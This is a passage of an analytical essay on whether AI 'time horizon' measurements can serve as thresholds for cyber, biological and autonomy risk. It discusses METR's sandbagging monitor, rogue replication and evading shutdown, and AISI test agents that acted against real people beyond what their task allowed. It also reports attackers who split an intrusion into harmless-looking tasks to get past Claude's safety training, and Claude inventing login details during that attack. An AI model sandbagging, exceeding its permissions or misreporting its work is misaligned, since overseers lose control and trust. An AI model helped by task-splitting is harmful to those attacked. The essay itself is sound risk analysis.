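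In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline, and a system that could solve every benchmark task raised it much further. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase. This is a problem for any method based on expert hours, because expert hours bear mainly on the chance that an attack succeeds and much less on how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. The experts' estimates of these other quantities also varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The variation was greater for the hardest tasks, on which a threshold for dangerous capability would depend. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

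An analyst could replace the two benchmarks with a time horizon and ask how likely each step becomes when the attacker's AI has an eight-hour horizon. The horizon would stay useful for longer, since Opus 4.5 was already solving about 82% of a Cybench subset in late 2025. But an expert can read a Cybench task and judge which real attacks it resembles, which is much harder to do with "eight hours of skilled work". A time horizon also wouldn't fill the biggest gap in the tests. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for manipulating people, so they had to use hacking scores for those steps too.

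Records of real attacks suggest that difficulty is a poor guide to danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped a year of misuse of Anthropic's models onto the same catalogue of tactics. Its results cast doubt on the usual practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also reports skeptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability to cause one, but it does show that harm depends on more than ability.

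### Where hours are the wrong unit

Some steps take a long time but little work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses "time horizon" to mean how long an attacker pursues a goal, including preparation, which is quite different from METR's measure. A patient attacker can wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts, so an attack that lasts six months might contain only 20 hours of skilled work. If an analyst compared the six months in an incident report with a model's horizon, the attack would look far out of reach. The analyst should compare only the 20 hours, because waiting is no harder for an AI system than for a person.

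Other steps are hard because someone has to think of them. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a real computing platform, and one found a chain of five independent steps that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. AISI reports that this cost less than £150 in tokens. Its engineers could follow the chain but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An estimate of how long a human would take to make such a discovery is close to meaningless, because a person who has the idea may need only an afternoon while others may never finish, and METR's average leaves out the people who fail.

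Expert hours also measure the wrong person's time if the threat model is about novices. RAND, an American research institute, gave people eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to solve hard capture-the-flag challenges. Its paper *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the challenges were very difficult for novices and even for technical users, some of whom had a background in security. With today's agents, people without such expertise can solve all of them. AI matters to these attackers because it lets them complete a step at all, and expert hours measure that only indirectly.

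Work done by teams is also hard to convert into expert hours. A job that takes five specialists a week adds up to 200 hours, but none of them could do it alone in that time, because each lacks the skills of the other four. The job may be easier for a model with all five skills than its length suggests. Ranking tasks by the team's time can cause the opposite error when people work in parallel. A team of four that solves a task in two hours may have done eight hours of work, so its time makes the task look easier than it is.

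Attackers may also need money, equipment or other people's cooperation, none of which can be measured in hours of skilled work. Testing such steps realistically is risky. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test, going beyond what the task allowed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test, which made the range safer but excluded any step that involves the outside world.

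All of these problems are worse in biology, where the available times are mostly for single desk tasks. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needs several hours to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions), and a model needs seconds. AI tools might cut the time needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. The models AISI tested in 2025 could find the right DNA sequences but struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. For example, they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

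Adding up the expert hours for each step would not give the length of a whole project. Much laboratory time is spent waiting for things to grow, and experiments fail for reasons that even experienced people struggle to identify. The work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. A step that counts as ten minutes of a trained biologist's time may require years of training, and a beginner with perfect instructions may get it wrong for months.

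Public estimates of the expert hours needed for a complete biological pathway are scarce, and there is a good reason not to publish them. A list of every step, with the time it takes and where people usually get stuck, would be useful to an attacker. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a 40-hour horizon, for example, is long or short compared with the work required. Trials that compare people working with and without AI don't need the conversion into hours, because they directly measure how much further people get with AI.

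## Using a horizon to argue that autonomy risk is low

A horizon can be useful evidence even if nobody knows how many expert hours a catastrophe would take. If a model's horizon is short and can't grow much in the next few months, an analyst only has to show that the dangerous project is well beyond that horizon. METR argued this way about two OpenAI models in 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. This argument is the most serious use so far of a time horizon as an indicator of risk.

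### The dangers METR wanted to rule out

In its GPT-5 report, METR considered two kinds of autonomy risk that also appear in the November report. One is AI research automation, which METR defines as AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI help, or otherwise causing a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. The other is rogue replication, where AI systems get and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown.

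The GPT-5 report also covered strategic sabotage, such as a model misleading its evaluators. METR mostly dropped this in November because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing answer might require much closer work with the developer.

METR explicitly excluded misuse, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and persuasion from both reports. Its finding of low risk therefore doesn't apply to people using the model to cause harm, and METR never proposed the horizon as a replacement for thresholds in those areas.

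Both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR also wanted to cover models that OpenAI had not yet built. For GPT-5, it considered "incremental" development, meaning an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That was a small increase in horizon, from about 1.6 hours to 2.3. METR later admitted that this definition was somewhat circular, because it amounts to promising that the next models will be safe as long as they aren't much better. In November, it asked what OpenAI could develop in the next six months.

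### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

METR first measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its original task suite. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase was between those expected from seven-month and four-month doubling times, so METR saw no sign of a jump.

METR then looked for reasons why the true figure might be much higher.

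| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven tasks that METR considered faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes (2 to 17.4 hours) |

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but the gains beyond five million were modest. The model did worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's. METR also tried two projects that it thinks would take a programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells you when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had.

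METR then extrapolated by resampling its data many times, with each resample giving a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, so it started the growth 60 days earlier. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded. This worst case reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believes that most other ways of doing the calculation give horizons below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

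The worst case is about five times the main estimate, or 2.3 doublings, so it depends heavily on the starting estimate. Multiplying the most generous estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes, by the same factor gives about 26 hours, which is above METR's bound. This calculation is rough because the factor of five already includes some uncertainty about the starting point. METR called 5 hours 15 minutes "far from concerning", which seems right for the model it tested but less obviously right for that model's successors.

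Finally, METR compared a 20-hour horizon with the two dangers. A model with that horizon would fail more than half the time on projects like rebuilding a Flash video game only by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on many tasks that take a person a day.

METR thinks that is too unreliable for a tenfold speed-up of AI research. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, people would still have to review, correct and understand it. If those steps take a tenth as long as writing the code would, the work can go at most ten times faster. A larger speed-up requires AI to do nearly all the engineering with hardly any human checking. Rogue replication would require a different kind of reliability, because the system would have to carry out complex operations while police and fraud investigators were looking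 for it.

METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low, provided that the trend held. In the November report, METR claims only that a 20-hour horizon isn't enough for either danger, and doesn't say at what horizon either would begin. That claim is enough for the argument, but it doesn't provide a threshold for danger. If a model had a 25-hour horizon, METR could no longer use this argument to call it safe, but the model wouldn't have crossed any threshold that METR had set.

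### What the argument assumes

The extrapolation works only if the trend does not break. METR warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break it, and METR had been making such forecasts for only eight months. The trend had also broken quite recently. Epoch AI found that two separate trends best fitted METR's horizons since 2023, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. If the doubling time had halved again in November 2025, from four months to two, the main estimate alone would have reached almost 22 hours after six months.

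METR also assumes that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. It had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems but make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a trial in early 2025, AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no benefit, although the models of the time had horizons of about an hour. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because it is METR's reason for treating the horizon as an upper bound on real ability.

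The evidence for it soon became outdated. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median reported increase in speed was threefold. People may well be overestimating the benefit, since METR's own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and real gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. Even so, a finding of no benefit was no longer a reliable guide to current tools.

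Some of the other assumptions depend on what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of nothing that would contradict the main results. It also provided confidential information in support of the 20-hour bound. METR did not verify these statements. Sato, of METR, said that METR had withheld some details of a similar checklist from the GPT-5 report, but that none of the omissions affected the report's conclusions. OpenAI also had to approve both reports before publication. METR says that OpenAI checked only for confidential material, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

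The last assumption is that the model wasn't sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly to hide its ability. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An automated monitor flagged seven of them, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones.

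METR adds that a model this unreliable probably couldn't carry out sophisticated deception. This argument is partly circular, because the evidence of unreliability comes from the same kind of test that a deceptive model would try to fail. The results also agreed with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the amount of training, which is more reassuring.

### How the forecast turned out

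By April 2026, METR was using the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, so the forecast needs converting to it. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours on the new suite, and METR's correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon changed by a similar proportion, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes corresponds to 17 to 21 hours on the new suite.

METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, at about six and a half hours, well under that limit. This result is also close to the trend. With a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November grows to 4.2 hours by early February, or about 6.6 hours on the new suite before the March correction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was also below the limit, although the forecast covered only OpenAI.

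After February the test becomes much weaker. By May, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 and could not reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview, the two models that had exceeded AISI's trends for hacking. METR's forecast held for the models it could measure, but if a model had exceeded the worst case in the spring, METR probably couldn't have detected it with this suite. METR might have anticipated this problem, since a composite of the best agents scored only about ten hours on the original suite.

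### After the horizon ran out

An argument that autonomy risk is low because a model's time horizon is short requires a known upper bound on that horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon already extended to 66 hours in February 2026, before any extrapolation.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had also become too easy by February 2026. In that month's risk report, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the most important question, which was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even unanimous agreement with it would be compatible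 with a 40% chance.

Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. After Anthropic contacted them, most said they had meant an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. One never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

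METR's more important objection was that AI doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up a lot. METR suggested watching for this directly, for instance by tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

Anthropic's second risk report, from August, again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

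METR no longer tries to judge autonomy risk from one measurement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations inside a developer. The first examines incidents with the developer's models and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The second assesses whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without getting caught. The third measures how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities.

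A review from October 2026 shows how much harder it had become to argue that risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

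The models' limited ability was therefore still the main reason for reassurance, as in 2025. But METR could no longer support this reason with a horizon of under three hours and a worst case of under 20 hours.

### Measuring the speed-up itself

Inferring the risk of AI research automation from a horizon requires estimates of how well the model does on real research, how much time that saves researchers, and how much faster AI then improves. Each of these estimates can be badly wrong. In the autumn of 2026, METR skipped them by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then asking how much of the change was due to AI.

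Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study at Anthropic by METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

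Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the result, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

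The estimate also has weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it shares the horizon's bias towards work that is easy to score.

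Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

Even so, the direct measurement showed something people had not inferred from the models' abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

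### Twice the progress, ten times the labour

The doubling refers to the progress of the models, so it can't be compared directly with the tenfold speed-up of researchers that METR wanted to rule out in 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how the two are related in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Models improve through better algorithms, at a rate *a*, and through more training computation, at a rate *c*, for a total rate of *a* + *c*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, the contribution from algorithms must rise to 2*a* + *c*. That is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old value, a multiple Cotra puts at about 2.5 to 3. Part of the acceleration may have other causes, so Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

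Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computation. With no extra computation for experiments, doubling algorithmic progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

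Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, Anthropic had reached or nearly reached AI research automation, as METR defined it in 2025, by the autumn of 2026. Around that time, the best public models had a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's newest suite. The dangerous level, which METR had not specified, might then be around 40 hours or higher, since Anthropic's staff also use stronger, unreleased models. One rough calculation about one company is too little evidence to set a threshold, but it is the best check so far on METR's claim that 20 hours was not enough to be dangerous.

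### A threshold that counts expectations

Anthropic's safety policy includes a measure of this kind. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

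In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

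In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

A threshold that required an observed doubling would always trigger late, because it takes months of data to establish a growth rate. Counting an expected doubling avoids the delay but leaves more to the developer's judgement. Almost four months passed between the July models and the declaration. At the rate METR reported in November, the horizon of the best models roughly doubles in that time.

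### Using the growth rate of the horizon

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement also relies on a rate, namely generational improvement five times as fast as in 2024. A critic could object that a "generation" has no fixed size, since companies decide what counts as one. The threshold is also a very late warning, because a fivefold acceleration would have to continue for months before it counted.

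The growth rate of the time horizon would be a more definite measure. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Fivefold acceleration would mean a doubling every 18 days, and a regulator could set an earlier warning at twice the normal speed, or a doubling every 45 days. After six months at that speed, the horizon would be four times as long as on the old trend. That gap would be visible even if measurements were off by a factor of two, as long as the suite had enough long tasks. The rule also wouldn't depend on whether a "20-hour task" really takes 20 hours.

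In 2026, however, this rule would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. METR's November figure had the horizon doubling about every 110 days, no faster than before. The change of suite may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that METR's chart covers public models. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone would fit steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

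A faster growth rate also doesn't show that AI is doing the research. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the Time Horizon 1.1 results, expected growth of about tenfold a year to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On that view, much of the faster growth came from a change in how companies trained their models. To tell the two causes apart, a regulator would need a developer's records of computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as horizons for its unreleased models.

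## Whether misuse needs long autonomous tasks

METR's argument from short horizons covered only what AI systems might do by themselves. A person who misuses a model can supply the goal, the plan and the persistence, and ask the model only for the parts it does well. Someone who spends a year on a weapon might ask a thousand questions, none of which would take an expert more than half an hour to answer. A model with a short horizon could help throughout such a project.

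Developers write their biological thresholds with this kind of help in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists six companies' thresholds as of May 2025. Nearly all describe how much a model would help a person, often someone with little scientific training, make or use a weapon. The one exception is in OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can also reach by carrying out the whole engineering of a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. None of the thresholds mentions the length of task a model can complete. Anthropic assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year.

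*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity experts told Anthropic that AI would add to the risk mostly by assisting with slow processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic therefore doesn't aim to block isolated facts that anyone can look up. But a model doesn't need a long time horizon to give a long series of answers, provided the person keeps track of the project between answers.

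### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had never used for a model before. They included classifiers, which are separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 80 minutes on its original suite. Even the upper end of the interval on the newer suite was 2.8 hours. A developer that relied on an eight-hour threshold would have released Opus 4 without the extra protections.

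Anthropic activated the new safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. It announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if it didn't. Anthropic had ruled out the need for them with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but could not do so with Opus 4.

The main evidence was a planning trial described in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk, so Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for Anthropic to be confident.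 Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic's other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 needed to cross the threshold. But it scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that the protections were necessary.

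Lowering the horizon threshold would not have solved the problem. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and left it under the ordinary protections because its uplift in the same trial was only 1.70 times. METR measured Sonnet 4's horizon at 68 minutes, 12 minutes shorter than Opus 4's. No rule based on horizons could have reliably separated the two models, since the interval for Opus 4's horizon alone ran from one hour to almost three.

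Anthropic's own general checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours, was also inconclusive. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems, but the threshold was more than half. On a second test it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, above the 20% threshold, but Anthropic considered that test too easy by then to be useful.

This case is strong evidence against replacing biological thresholds with a horizon, because under an eight-hour rule Anthropic would have had no reason to run the trial that raised the question of whether Opus 4 passed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. Opus 4 was not known to be dangerous, and nearly a year later, when Anthropic assessed the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it still found it hard to be confident about whether a model passes that threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination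 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the company now simply treats several Claude models as having passed it.

### What happens when people use the models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

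Opus 4 was one of the models, so this is close to a direct test of Anthropic's concern. The result is mildly reassuring, but so few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

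Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how to judge whether cells look healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. A longer time horizon on software tasks does not help a model teach these skills. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a longer horizon might help there because an agent can check them on a computer.

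Agents with short time horizons were already good at some of this work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three. In laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA with the expected sequences. METR had measured o4-mini's time horizon on software tasks at under 80 minutes.

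Uplift is much larger when the whole task can be done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The experts had no AI and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

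The models in that study included o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose software horizons were between roughly 40 and 95 minutes. If their horizons in biology were similar, which nobody has shown, they would have been well able to handle half-hour questions. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. For questions like these, testing the model alone therefore gives adequate warning, and may even overstate what a novice would get from the model. Such tests don't stay useful for long, however. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models soon approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests.

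According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. These trials mostly leave out this group, and a trial limited to complete beginners could miss the people a model helps most.

### One model, several levels of danger

A model has a single time horizon on software tasks, but it can help far more with one kind of weapon than with another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports a trial by Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using a search engine and others an unreleased model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used.

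The model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and biology showed the least cause for concern. Experts rated some of its instructions as expert-level in all four fields, so good instructions alone didn't predict better plans. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to test each field separately. Amazon then addressed the problem with more training and updated content filters, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. These changes would hardly affect a software horizon, although they made the product safer.

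Uplift doesn't always grow with the horizon either. In trials that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 of these errors on average. Those with Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than twice as long, made 6.6, so the longer horizon brought no visible improvement. This is not good evidence that Opus 4.6 was worse, because each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With the next model, Mythos Preview, the average was 4.3.

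Unlike uplift, a time horizon is also not measured against a baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI developer Reflection compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3, to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add. A model with a 40-hour horizon adds little risk if attackers can already get an equally capable one, but a model with a one-hour horizon may add a lot if it is the first that can explain a particular technique.

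### Attackers who work with agents

Much misuse falls between asking for advice and handing over the whole job. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had to intervene at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

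The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, which helped them get past Claude's safety training and meant that no single task had to be long. At the time, no Claude model had a horizon above two hours on METR's original suite, so an eight-hour threshold would have missed this case as well. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results. Such mistakes might have caused a longer attack without supervision to fail.

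Some harms require almost no time horizon. A person can write a convincing fraudulent message in a few minutes, and GPT-4, with a horizon of under ten minutes, could already do the same. A program that turns a photograph of a real person into a sexual image isn't an agent and has no time horizon. The damage depends on how many messages or images people make, how cheaply they can make them, and whether the developer's safeguards stop them. A law that required safeguards only for models with a time horizon above some number of hours would not cover these harms.

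### What a longer horizon adds

Short tasks are enough for misuse only if somebody can divide the project into them, recognise a wrong answer and put the pieces together. A skilled attacker can do this but a novice often can't, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason the models helped their participants less than expected from benchmark scores. An agent that can do the whole job removes the need for that skill. A longer horizon therefore matters most for the attackers who are least able to supervise the model, at least where the work is digital. RAND's results with novices show that this has already begun in hacking.

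There are signs of the same change at the desk stage of biology. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol by itself, as an agent with extra tools. The protocols from five such runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for those by biologists working with the model, so having a trained biologist in charge made no clear difference. None of the protocols was complete, and even a perfect one would still leave the laboratory work to be done.

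Longer horizons also let one person run more operations. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, and the operator spends ten minutes checking the agent after each block of work. If the operator can trust the agent with one-hour blocks, the attack needs 40 checks, or almost seven hours of the operator's time. With eight-hour blocks, it needs five checks, or 50 minutes. In a 40-hour week, the operator could run six attacks in the first case and 48 in the second. The true gain would be smaller, because a long block that fails wastes more work and takes longer to repair. The relevant measure is closer to the 80% horizon than the 50% one, since an operator can't leave an agent alone if half its work is wrong.

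This second effect doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and it has no obvious threshold. The espionage group could presumably have attacked some of its targets without AI, but Claude let it attack more of them with the same number of people. A horizon growing tenfold in a year would steadily raise the number of targets a group could attack, without a new kind of attack becoming possible at any point.

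### How much horizon each threat needs

The AI time horizon a threat requires is roughly the length of the longest task that the attackers can neither do themselves nor split into parts they can check. The same harm can therefore require a much longer horizon for one group of attackers than for another.

| Threat model | What people contribute | Horizon the AI needs | Usefulness of a horizon as a warning |
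|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages and abusive images | The target and the intent | Minutes, or none | None |
| Novice making a known biological weapon with advice | A year of persistence and all the laboratory work | Probably under an hour or two for each answer | Poor; uplift trials are better |
| Expert team developing a new biological weapon | Training, equipment and judgement | Unclear; useful help can be short | Poor to moderate |
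| Skilled hackers using agents as staff | Targets, approval and checking | One to two hours was enough in 2025 | Moderate; a longer horizon means more targets |
| Novice handing over a complete cyberattack | The target and the money | Close to the whole attack, such as 20 hours | Good, if measured on hacking tasks |
| AI research automation and rogue replication | Little or nothing | Probably more than 20 hours | Good, until the suite runs out |

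The entries in hours are rough. The two hours in the hacking row come from a single campaign, and nobody has measured how long a horizon the biological rows require. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers: a horizon is a weaker indicator of danger when a person contributes more.

The need for long autonomous tasks is hardest to judge for the expert team. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic valued it most for condensing weeks of reading across several fields into one session. That saves a lot of human time, but METR wouldn't count it as a long task because the reading can be split into separate pieces. They also found the model poor at telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, and a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks doesn't test that judgement.

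Anthropic has nevertheless become less sure that experts gain little. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its strongest model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models, so a developer relying on the time horizon would have had no usable number for Mythos 5.

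## Economic usefulness and danger measured by one number

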